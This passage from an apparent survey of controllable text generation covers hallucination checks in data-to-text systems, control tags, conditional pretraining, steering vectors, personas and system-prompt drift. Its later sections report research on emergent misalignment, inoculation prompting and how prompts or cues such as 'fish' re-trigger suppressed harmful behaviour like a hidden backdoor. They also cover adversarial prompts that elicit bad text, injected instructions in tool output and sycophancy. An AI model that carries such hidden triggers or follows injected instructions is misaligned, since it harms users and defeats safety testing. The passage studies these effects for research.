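2. To find omissions, the model takes the generated text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. A fact that does not follow counts as omitted.
3. To find inventions, the model takes all the facts together as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis. If the text does not follow, it says something that the input does not support.

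For the sentence about bringing children to Blue Spice, the model assigned a 4% probability that "Blue Spice is a pub" follows from the text, so the method counts the pub as omitted. The riverside location passed with 97%. The probability that the sentence follows from the two facts was 11%, so the method also correctly reports invented content.

On the outputs of the challenge systems, the inference model and the slot-matching script agreed on whether a text was correct in 93.3% of cases. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements and judged the inference model right in 45. The model caught claims that correspond to no slot, such as "with full service", which the script ignored. But it also rejected some correct paraphrases, including "cheap" for a price below £20 and "adult-only" for a place that is not family-friendly, and it accepted "high restaurant" as a statement about high prices.

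The slot-matching script remained more accurate than inference in the domain it was written for. On TGen outputs labelled by experts, the script was right 99.5% of the time and inference 97.8%. On the workers' more varied texts, accuracy fell to 88.5% for the script and 70.0% for inference. TGen's own classifier was far worse at detecting errors, since 88% of the TGen outputs it flagged were correct. It can still help choose among candidates, because false alarms that affect all of them equally don't change their ranking.

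A check based on inference doesn't have to be rewritten for each new subject. On the WebNLG data, which cover many kinds of encyclopedic facts, it agreed with human ratings more than 75% of the time. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 of the disagreements and found the human rating wrong in 42. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (2020) instead used a classifier trained on the data at hand, and reports that it detected errors 4.2% to 14.2% more accurately than earlier rule-based checks.

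### How accurate are large models?

Large language models can write from data that was not in their training set, given only an instruction. At first they were less reliable than the best systems for describing restaurants. *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2023) found unsupported information in about 10% to 15% of ChatGPT's texts. A year later, Kasner and Dušek tested several open models with 7 billion parameters on harder material, such as weather data and ice hockey results, and found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the texts.

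Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, had specialists check 100 WebNLG texts from each of three systems.

| System | Major inventions | Minor inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, a smaller pretrained model trained on WebNLG | 40% | 22% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with an instruction | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| Rule-based program written by GPT-4.1 agents | 0% | 0% | 6% |

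The third system returns to hand-coded generators, but language model agents write the code instead of people. The agents wrote, tested and revised Python programs, averaging 168 lines, that then ran without a language model. Two software engineers repaired omissions in the code, usually within five minutes each, whereas a neural network can't be edited directly in this way. No inventions appeared in a sample of 100, but with so small a sample the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

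Longer inputs are harder. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) tested several models on 100 inputs in each of five domains and used GPT-5.1 to count the errors. The table shows the average number of errors per text. The last column is for a small model trained on texts that a larger model had written from similar data.

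| Data | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about people, places and things | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Ice hockey games | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 0.03 |
| Mobile phone specifications | 1.05 | 0.49 | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| Charts | 0.53 | 0.99 | 2.11 | 0.36 |
| Weather forecasts | 0.76 | 2.53 | 6.10 | 4.47 |

Better training examples made a large difference, as they had with the restaurant generators. The trained small model beat GPT-4.1 in four domains but did badly on weather, where the text has to summarise an input averaging about 3,300 tokens. GPT-5.1 and human annotators agreed closely on how to rank the systems, but much less on which statements were misleading or impossible to check.

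For short inputs, the error rates of newer models are close to zero. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models write texts from sets of one to nine facts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, scored how faithful each text was to its input. The models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 4.97 out of 5 in English and 4.85 in Upper Sorbian. Kimi K3 found invented content in 0.6% to 0.7% of their texts and omissions in 0.3% to 0.5%. The smallest models scored 4.70 in English but 1.43 in Upper Sorbian.

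*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), a benchmark in which models draw their own conclusions from databases, also reports low hallucination rates, with zero for most models and below 5% for the rest. But it counts as hallucinations only statements that are true in the world and cannot be derived from the data, so a plain misreading of the data would not count.

Kochelka and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models write less faithfully when the input contradicts what they learned in training, so they made some inputs false by swapping names, places or dates. This lowered the average score by only 0.05 points when Kimi K3 judged the texts, and by 0.18 when DeepSeek V4 Pro judged them. The smaller figure is more credible, because Kimi K3's scores matched human ones exactly in 71% of a separate test sample, against 48% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, Kimi K3 scored texts 0.16 to 0.35 points higher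 than people scored the same texts, so the near-perfect averages may be slightly too high.

The choice of judge may also explain why Lango and Dušek saw a much larger effect. In their automatic test, which used Llama 3.3 as the judge, the share of Llama 3.3's own texts with unsupported facts rose from 2.7% for true inputs to 20.9% for false ones. The rate for the rule-based program also doubled, from 3.4% to 6.9%, although the program has no knowledge that the input could contradict, so at least part of the increase must come from the judge or the altered inputs.

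Real conflicts do occur, though rarely. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year, despite an instruction to keep every value as given. Kochelka and colleagues then told the models to treat the input as authoritative and not to correct it, but the average score barely changed.

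## Tags and learned vectors as control inputs to pretrained models (2016–2026)

The large models in these tests received their facts as ordinary text, with no separate input for a dialogue act or a speaker vector. Translation researchers had already put a control signal in the input text in 2016. German speakers address friends as "du" and strangers as "Sie", but English has only "you", so the right German pronoun is often unclear from the English. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) let the user choose by adding a control tag, a special token meaning "polite" or "informal", to the end of the English sentence. The network, an encoder–decoder with attention, needed no new parts.

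Sennrich and colleagues trained the network on 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles. Using rules based on pronouns and imperative verbs on the German side, they labelled 0.48 million pairs as polite and 1.09 million as informal, and left the rest neutral. They attached the correct tag to only half of the labelled sentences, so that the network would also work without one. They also gave half of the neutral sentences a random tag, to keep the network from learning to add a pronoun whenever a tag was present, even where it did not belong.

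They tested the network on 2,000 sentences containing "you" or a related word.

| Tag | Polite | Informal | Neutral | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 351 | 1,471 | 178 | 20.7 |
| Polite | 1,728 | 64 | 208 | 17.9 |
| Informal | 28 | 1,831 | 141 | 20.2 |
| Same as the human translation | 567 | 1,272 | 161 | 23.9 |

The paper reports success rates of 96% for the polite tag and 98% for the informal tag, counting neutral translations as successes. Only 86% of the translations were explicitly polite when the tag asked for politeness, and 92% were explicitly informal when it asked for informality. As in Ficler and Goldberg's tests, the same rules labelled the training data and scored the output. Here, though, a model has less room to satisfy the rules without changing the politeness, because politeness in German grammar is mostly a matter of pronoun choice. The tag did not always determine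 the output. "You foolish boy" was translated with the informal "du" even under the polite tag, since the sentence itself is strong evidence of informality.

### CTRL

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, extended tagging to a transformer with 1.63 billion parameters, trained on 140 gigabytes of text. They split the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and started each with a tag for its source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or Horror. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) reports around 50 of these tags. They required no manual labelling because the source of each text was already known.

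At every step, a transformer's attention compares the current position with all earlier tokens, including the tag, and takes a weighted average of their contents. The network can therefore re-read the tag directly at word 200, whereas an LSTM that receives it once has to preserve it through 199 updates. In symbols,

$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{j\le t}a_{t,j}\,v_j,\qquad a_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}$$

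where learned matrices compute a query $q$, a key $k$ and a content vector $v$ for each token, and $d$ is the length of the keys. The tag contributes $a_{t,\text{tag}}\,v_{\text{tag}}$. That is a bias term with its own gate, which can reopen like the one in the 2016 restaurant system. CTRL has 16 such attention operations in each of its 48 layers.

CTRL continued the prompt "A knife" as a story about a spider and a scream when given the Horror tag, and as a satisfied customer's review when given the Reviews tag. Adding a rating of 5.0 or 1.0 after the Reviews tag produced praise or complaints. In part of the training data, Keskar and colleagues also put each document's web address before its text, so users can prompt the model with an invented address. They wrote one for a CNN story about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. The story was about Bush and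 Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

The generated text fits the era and genre of its tag but gets facts wrong. The invented address was dated September 2007, three months after Blair had left office, and the 2018 story announced a first meeting between two people who had met the year before. The paper also relies on printed samples and does not report how often the text matched its tag.

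Like Lipton and colleagues with their beer reviews, Keskar and colleagues ran the model in reverse, using a sentence to infer its most probable source. The result was fragile. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the top source from a forum for unpopular opinions to one for simple explanations.

### Which styles a tag can control

In *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation*, Tsai, Oraby and colleagues (2021) measured how reliably style tags work, which CTRL's samples had not shown. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to express dialogue acts with one style tag at a time. The output matched the tag in 99.9% of cases for first-person or second-person pronouns, 96.4% for short sentences and 80.1% for long ones, but only 19.6% for descriptive sentences, defined as having more than two adjectives. About 95% of the training sentences had fewer than two adjectives,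 so the model had few descriptive examples. Ficler and Goldberg's much smaller LSTM had matched these results for styles that a rule can detect by looking for particular words, and had reached 85.7% on its own definition of "descriptive" with millions of training sentences. The number of examples seems to matter more here than the architecture.

For styles without a simple rule, Tsai and colleagues compared the tag with weighted decoding, in which a style classifier scored the words. Three people also rated 40 outputs per style from 1 to 5.

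| Style | Tag (classifier) | Weighted decoding (classifier) | Tag (people) | Weighted decoding (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 70.0% | 42.5% | 3.88 | 3.95 |
| Positive | 17.5% | 65.0% | 3.48 | 3.42 |
| Negative | 7.5% | 25.0% | 2.78 | 2.86 |
| Empathetic | 21.5% | 31.0% | not tested | not tested |

Weighted decoding scored almost four times as high on positive sentiment according to the classifier, but human raters saw no advantage. Weighted decoding had used the same classifier to choose its words, so it had in effect optimised its own score. Tsai and colleagues conclude that weighted decoding is the better method for complex styles, but their human ratings support this only for fluency, where it led on all three styles.

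The automatic and human measures of content also disagreed. The slot error rate, which again counts only placeholders, stayed near 1% with every tag, about the same as without one. But human judges found that 15% to 22.5% of the tagged outputs dropped a slot and 12.5% to 22.5% added content. When asked for a long sentence giving a restaurant's name and city, the model added that the restaurant served Taiwanese dishes. Even without a tag, it added that the restaurant served curry.

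### Labelling text as good or bad

A tag can also mark quality. Text from the internet contains insults, private addresses and badly written code, and a model trained to predict it learns to produce them. The obvious remedy is to delete the bad text, but then the model also loses whatever else that text could have taught it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept everything and labelled it, a method called conditional training:

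1. A program scores every sentence of the training text, for example with a classifier for offensive language.
2. It puts a "good" tag before each sentence that passes a threshold and a "bad" tag before each that fails.
3. The model trains on all of it with the ordinary word prediction loss.
4. At generation time, the text starts with the "good" tag.

By Bayes' rule, requesting the good label changes the probability of a sentence $x$ to

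$$P(x\mid\text{good})=P(x)\,\frac{P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

The threshold makes $P(\text{good}\mid x)$ either 0 or 1. If 10% of sentences are bad, a perfectly trained model conditioned on "good" would multiply the probability of every good sentence by $1/0.9$ and set that of every bad one to 0, so it would write like a model trained only on the good sentences. The hope is that training on the bad 10% as well teaches the model more about language.

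Korbak and colleagues trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens. Tagging reduced the average toxicity score of the output, which is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is offensive, from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. Tagging each sentence worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. Deleting bad documents controlled output almost as well as tagging, and was better at making Python code follow a style guide. But when the goal was to avoid personal information or badly formatted code, deletion moved the model's predictions further from those of GPT-3, a much stronger model, than any other method did. The tagged models were slightly more accurate than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage. They did worse on programming problems, where only the model trained with deletion matched ordinary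 training.

The same classifier labelled the data and graded the output, as with the emotional chatbot ECM, so the thirteenfold reduction applies only to what that classifier can detect.

The experiment also compared when to introduce the tags. On personal information, a model trained with tags throughout produced 13 detected items per 10,000 characters, compared with 18 when tags were introduced halfway through training and 23 when they were used only for the last tenth. The difference was larger under attack. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts designed to draw out bad text, over ten rounds, each building on the most successful prompts so far. The model with tags throughout took ten rounds to become as bad as the late-tagged model was after one. However, every model was still getting worse when the test ended. The models predict text from the prompt as well as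 the tag, so a prompt full of insults can still make bad text more likely.

### Tags that only group documents

Nearly all training text has a web address, though most of it has no quality label. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's site address before its text for the first 90% of training and left the addresses out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters then averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, against 55.7% with ordinary training on the same 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The final stretch without addresses is needed because a model trained with them throughout scored 50.3% when they were missing. Sennrich and colleagues had avoided this dependence by leaving half their sentences untagged.

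Replacing every address with a random string gave the same 56.7%. A model can therefore benefit from tags in training by learning which documents belong together, even if the tags are meaningless. Controlling the output does require meaningful addresses, because otherwise a user could not invent a useful one. On a test of common-sense questions, the model trained with readable addresses scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address also made the model's output less toxic. Gao and colleagues did each training run only once because of the cost, but they estimate that chance variation is small.

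*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a drawback to this help in experiments with artificial grammars. Models trained with tags were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. With a longer prompt they caught up, and then did better on downstream tasks. A model that can get the source from a tag has less practice inferring it from the text. Wen's group had seen the opposite imbalance in 2016, when the preceding words weakened the network's use of its control vector.

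### Naming a trait to keep it out

Korbak's method needs a label for each sentence. A less laborious variant describes a whole data set with a single system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation). In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, a model trained this way uses both Spanish and capitals everywhere. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once they removed that line, but still often used capitals. When the line named capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

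Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the trait unsurprising, so training changes the model less. The word prediction loss supports this, because its gradient with respect to the score of the correct next token has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives the token. If a Spanish word has probability 0.001 after an English question but 0.95 after the instruction to speak Spanish, the gradient shrinks from 0.999 to 0.05. The capitals are as surprising as before, so nearly all the learning is about writing in capitals.

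If the explanation is right, a prompt should work only if the model already connects it with the trait. To test this, they first taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, and then used "You are Bob" as the training prompt. It suppressed Spanish about as well as the direct instruction. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, which the theory does not explain. A second paper on the method, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025), found that prompts that draw out a trait more strongly before training tend to suppress it better afterwards. In some cases, a prompt that drew out too much of a trait left the model with less of it than before.

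Inoculation prompting is mainly used against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples largely prevented this for three data sets, and the models still learned the narrow task. A prompt worded almost the same as an effective one, but without the mention of faulty code, had no effect. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models.

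### The trait comes back

Inoculation turns the training prompt into a control tag for the unwanted trait. Leaving the tag out is supposed to be safe, but users write their own prompts and may trigger the trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same format as those 90 examples, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. When they trained it with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did this in nine of ten training runs when tested without a system prompt. When the training prompt was restored at test time, the model gave its name as Hitler nearly every time.

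Other prompts also brought back the Hitler persona, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which forbids the behaviour. This probably happened because training did not require the model to use the prompt's meaning. The same prompt preceded every example, so its individual words predicted the trait as well as its meaning did, and no example paired those words with the opposite behaviour. Results varied widely between runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A different training prompt, about a well-known twentieth-century person, worked in every run and failed only with prompts very close to it.

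A data set can also contain an unintended tag. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a set of general questions. But when they changed "a road trip" to "a fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of the answers were harmful. "Fish" had become a control input because it appeared with the poison in the training data, and a safety test without fish-related prompts would have missed it.

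Training a model on its own output can reduce the spread of unwanted behavior to other subjects. GPT-4.1 was trained to answer trivia questions incorrectly when the prompt asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the training answers, the same prompt later led to misaligned replies on other subjects 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and variants of the prompt had no effect. In a repetition with two other models, training on their own output helped only one.

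O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to make the tag harder to trigger by accident. They added a new token, which no user's prompt could contain by chance, to the vocabulary of a model with 120 billion parameters. A new token means nothing to the model at first, so it cannot make a trait less surprising. To give it a meaning, they trained the model on 300 million tokens of invented documents in which AI systems behave badly in a quarantine mode marked by the token and well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with the token in the system prompt.

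Without the token, the model gave harmful advice at a rate of 0.21, against 0.49 for a model that had not seen the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. Styles in the same training data, such as answering in German or like Shakespeare, still carried over. But the ordinary English prompt "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode" raised the rate of harmful advice to 0.51 even without the token, and "sandbox" and "simulation" also raised it. None of these prompts had this effect before the fine-tuning on harmful advice. The documents had described the token in English, so the model had linked it to English words with similar meanings.

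The method was also difficult to tune. Training on six times as many documents made the model worse, and settings chosen for this model did little for a smaller one. An ordinary inoculation prompt did better than the token on harmful advice and about as well on the broader tests. But when the model learned by trial and error to give harmful advice, the token version trained on the most varied documents stayed safe in every run, while ordinary inoculation failed in at least one.

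Changing "always" to "never" can leave a prompt's effect intact, so comparing the wording of prompts is a poor way to predict which ones will bring back a suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activations just before it starts to answer. The closer they were to the activations under the training prompt, the more strongly the suppressed behaviour returned. This similarity predicted the effect better than any comparison of the texts.

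### From tags to trained vectors

Inside the network, a tag is a row in the table of token vectors. The soft prompts used for personalisation are trained vectors of the same kind, but they do not correspond to any token. They enter only at the first layer, whereas *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) supplies trained vectors, called a prefix, to every layer of a frozen model. This gives the vectors more influence because they do not depend on how the frozen lower layers transform them.

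A trained prefix is a set of vectors with about 0.1% as many parameters as the model, so one copy of the model can serve many tasks, each with its own prefix. On the restaurant data from the E2E challenge, a medium-sized GPT-2 scored 69.7 BLEU with a trained prefix and 68.2 with all its weights fine-tuned. The prefix's advantage was clearest with little training data, but it did slightly worse than fine-tuning at summarising news articles. The E2E challenge had also shown that BLEU scores hardly drop when a text leaves out a required piece of information.

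Prefixes lack the main convenience of tags, which is that anyone can read a word like "Horror" and guess its effect, or combine it with another tag. The numbers in a prefix, like those in a speaker embedding, have no assigned meaning.

### Reading a vector off the activations

A steering vector needs no gradient training at all. Chen, Arditi and colleagues described an automated recipe in *Persona Vectors* (2025), for traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts:

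1. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one calling for the trait and one discouraging it, and a list of questions.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge model discards answers that do not fit their prompt.
3. A program records the activations at a chosen layer while the model writes, and averages them for each group of answers.
4. The difference between the two averages is the vector for the trait.

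To steer, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the activation $h$ at every token:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{no trait}},\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

If the averages are $(3,1)$ with the trait and $(1,1)$ without it, the vector is $(2,0)$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The subtraction removes whatever the two groups share, such as the subject of the questions, but leaves any other differences between them. If the malicious answers are also shorter, the vector will make the model's answers shorter too, for the same reason that a professional tone brought Bergman films into Ficler and Goldberg's reviews.

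Chen and colleagues tested two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The vectors strengthened and weakened the traits as intended. After fine-tuning on various flawed data sets, the distance a model had moved along a vector also correlated with the strength of the trait in its answers, at 0.76 to 0.97. But subtracting a vector to repair such a model lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and stronger steering lowered it further.

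Adding the vector during fine-tuning did less damage, even though the vector pushes the model toward malice. The method works like inoculation. If the vector already supplies the malice in the training data, fine-tuning does not have to build it into the weights, and removing the vector afterward removes the malice.

### How far the vector resembles a speaker embedding

The next layer multiplies the steered activation by a weight matrix $W$:

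$$W(h+\alpha v)=Wh+\alpha Wv$$

The term $\alpha Wv$ is the same at every token, like the learned bias that a speaker embedding adds to the LSTM's gates.

The two vectors differ, however, in how they are produced. A speaker embedding is trained together with the matrix that multiplies it, so the network has only received the embedding at the strength used in training. A steering vector is added to a network whose weights are already fixed, and the user chooses its strength, $\alpha$. Large values of $\alpha$ produce activations unlike any in training.

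Transformers also rescale activations to a standard size before each block of a layer, whereas adding a bias inside an LSTM's gate involves no such rescaling. If the added vector is as long as the original activation and at right angles to it, rescaling the sum to the original activation's length shrinks the original content to $1/\sqrt2$, or 71%, of its size. If the vector is three times as long, only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32%, remains. The content that shrinks includes what the model needs to answer the question, which may partly explain the lower MMLU scores.

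### Recurrent models again

Recurrent language models became competitive with transformers again in the 2020s. Mamba and RWKV, like the LSTM, carry a fixed-size state from token to token, but they have many layers and train efficiently on large text collections. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose applied steering vectors to both models, computing the vectors from the difference between activations for contrasting answers. Steering changed the models' behaviour in the intended direction, as it does in transformers, but the size of the effect varied with the behaviour and the layer.

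The method carries over to these recurrent models because they also pass a vector from layer to layer and add each layer's output to it, so $v$ can be added there too. A transformer reads the steered activations of earlier tokens through attention, while a recurrent layer combines them into its state, where they accumulate like the slot signals in the SC-LSTM's memory cell. Steering should therefore persist in a recurrent model for some time after the program stops adding $v$.

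Because the state summarises all the text so far, Paulo and colleagues could also compute a steering vector for the state and add it there, which increased the effect somewhat. Doing the same in a transformer would require changing the stored keys and values of every earlier token.

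## Personas and style requests written in plain language (2018–2026)

Speaker embeddings, prefixes and steering vectors are lists of numbers that a user can't read or write. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the speaker's vector with a profile of about five short sentences, such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". Anyone can write a profile for a new character and check the character's replies against it.

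Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk created the Persona-Chat dataset in three steps. First, they wrote 1,155 profiles. Other workers then reworded each profile, for example turning "I like basketball" into "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan", so that researchers could test whether a model does more than match words. Finally, each worker in a pair received a random profile and the two got to know each other in character, while the software rejected messages that copied the profile. This produced 10,907 conversations with 162,064 messages. Zhang and colleagues reserved 100 profiles for testing, so the models were tested on profiles they had not seen in training.

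### Two ways to use a profile

The simplest network put the profile in front of the conversation and read everything with one LSTM, whose final state went to the decoder. A second network, called Profile Memory, stored each profile sentence as a separate vector, a weighted sum of its word vectors in which rare words count more. With these vectors as the rows of a matrix $F$, the decoder computes at each step

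$$a_t=\mathrm{softmax}(FW_a h_t),\qquad c_t=a_t^{\top}F,\qquad \hat x_t=\tanh(W_c[c_{t-1};x_t])$$

The vector $a_t$ gives each profile sentence a weight, $c_t$ is the weighted average of the sentences, and $\hat x_t$ replaces the ordinary word vector as the decoder's input. If the partner asks about pets, most of the weight can move to the sentence about a dog. Unlike the SC-LSTM's reading gate, these weights can rise again after falling. But they always sum to 1, so some part of the profile reaches the decoder even when none of it is relevant.

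The table shows the results on the test conversations. The last column shows how often the network gave the true reply a higher probability than all 19 replies from other conversations, so guessing would score 5%.

| Generator | Perplexity | True reply ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 38.1 | 9.2% |
| Profile in front of the conversation | 40.5 | 8.4% |
| Profile Memory | 34.5 | 12.5% |
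| Profile Memory, reworded profile | 38.2 | 10.8% |

Putting the profile in front of the conversation made the LSTM worse, perhaps because it had to fit both into one fixed-size state. Attending to the profile's sentences separately lowered perplexity by 9%. This gain disappeared with reworded profiles, so it probably came largely from words shared by the profile and the reply.

Zhang and colleagues then had people hold 100 conversations with each model and guess which of two profiles belonged to their partner. They were right 72% of the time with Profile Memory, compared with 51% for the network without a profile and 95% for human partners. Their ratings of the partner's consistency averaged 3.14 out of 5 with Profile Memory, 2.98 for the network without a profile and 4.36 for human partners. The difference of 0.16 between the two networks is smaller than its standard error of about 0.19.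 The profile clearly influenced what the network talked about, but there is little evidence that it made the network more consistent.

Later tests confirmed the weakness. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) treats finding contradictions as an inference task, much as Dušek and Kasner later did for restaurant facts. It counts two sentences as contradictory if they conflict logically or if the same persona would be unlikely to say both. *Will I Sound Like Me?* (2020) used the 2018 paper's data to test three newer models, which had to rank 31 possible replies, ten of them contradicting the profile. The models were "highly insensitive" to contradictory words. In one example, the profile includes "I am a blonde girl with short hair", but the model gave the last word of "I have really short hair and it is blonde" a probability of only about 0.2% (a perplexity of 461.6).

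*Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2019) attributes contradictions of a persona partly to the training loss, which penalises a wrong hair colour no more than any other improbable word and never compares a reply with the profile as a whole. Models using the speaker embeddings of 2016 had given contradictory ages for the same reason.

### Any description as a control input

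The Persona-Chat networks learned to use only the kind of profile they had seen in training. Instruction training removed this restriction for large language models. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on many kinds of requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to condition its output on a description of the desired text. Application builders can then put a persona, a style or a set of rules into the system prompt. Like a control tag, the system prompt is part of the text that the model reads, but it can contain any description.

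Plain-language requests remove the need for a fixed list of attributes and for labelled data. Ficler and Goldberg had to label all their training sentences, whereas a user can now ask for a short, enthusiastic review about the acting. But their labelling rules also gave "descriptive" a fixed definition that a program could check. In a plain-language request, the word's meaning depends on the model.

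Instructions in plain language can also conflict. A dialogue act or speaker embedding reached the decoder through a separate input that the user's message could not change, whereas a system prompt is part of the same text as that message. For *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, two public collections of chatbots. Developers use these prompts to set personalities, output formats, content policies and safety rules, but models often overlook a rule or fail to resolve conflicts between the developer's instructions and the user's. Training on realistic examples of such conflicts helped considerably, as did classifier-free guidance, but neither made the models reliable.

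Developers now train models to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt above the user and the user above text returned by tools such as web search. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) found that leading models still apply this ranking unevenly. Some models follow the system prompt when a user contradicts it but may still follow an instruction hidden in a tool's output.

The number of instructions matters too. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays that had to follow 10 to 160 rules at once, most of which required or banned particular words. With 80 rules or more, almost no essay followed all of them, regardless of how the list was formatted. This measure is strict, because a model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently, would follow all of them in 60% of essays with ten rules but in fewer than 2% with 80.

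### Drift in long conversations

A transformer's attention weights sum to 1, so a system prompt competes for attention with the conversation that follows it. Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether the prompt loses influence as the conversation grows in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). They let two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French" for one and an instruction to be joyful for the other. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and scored the answer with a program. For the French prompt, the score was the probability that the answer was in French.

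In 200 conversations, with prompts drawn from a set of 100, the model gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 also drifted. In one part of a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost level within each reply but dropped sharply between replies.

Li and colleagues therefore tried to restore the attention directly. Their method, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and shrinks the weights on all other tokens to match. With $k=0.5$, a share of 10% becomes 32%. This reduced drift but lowered the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation and using classifier-free guidance had the same drawback. When the methods lowered MMLU scores by similar amounts, guidance worked very well in the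 first round but poorly later, while repetition worked best in the later rounds. The success of split-softmax is only weak evidence that fading attention causes drift, since more attention to the prompt would probably improve obedience whatever the cause.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, studied much longer conversations of more than 100 rounds. They tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with the personas of eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. The user interviewed the character in half of the conversations and asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans, in the other half. At ten points in each conversation, the model also answered questions from standard tests.

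The models' consistency, style of speech and knowledge of their character all declined, especially when the user wanted practical help. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model without a persona, so the personas faded into the default assistant rather than turning into random ones. The longest conversations filled less than three quarters of any model's context window, so the system prompt had not been cut off. At the start, models with a persona followed general instructions less well and complied with harmful requests more often than models without one. These differences also shrank as the persona faded, except that both kinds of model followed instructions less well late in the practical conversations.

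Newer tests give different results on how soon models get worse at following instructions as a conversation grows. In *SEQUOR* (2026), accuracy at following a user's rules fell by an average of 27% over 50 turns when the user added or replaced rules. The best model, a version of Gemini, lost at most 12% in three of the test's settings. *ComplexIF* (2026) found no decline between 4 and 10 turns, and the rise in success of 0.53 percentage points per turn was within the margin of error.

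Models may break their instructions for reasons other than forgetting them. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), models did so within six turns, when the conversation filled at most 6.3% of the context window. They may have been adapting to the user's latest message. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy adds to the problem, because training rewards models for replies that fit what the other person expects.

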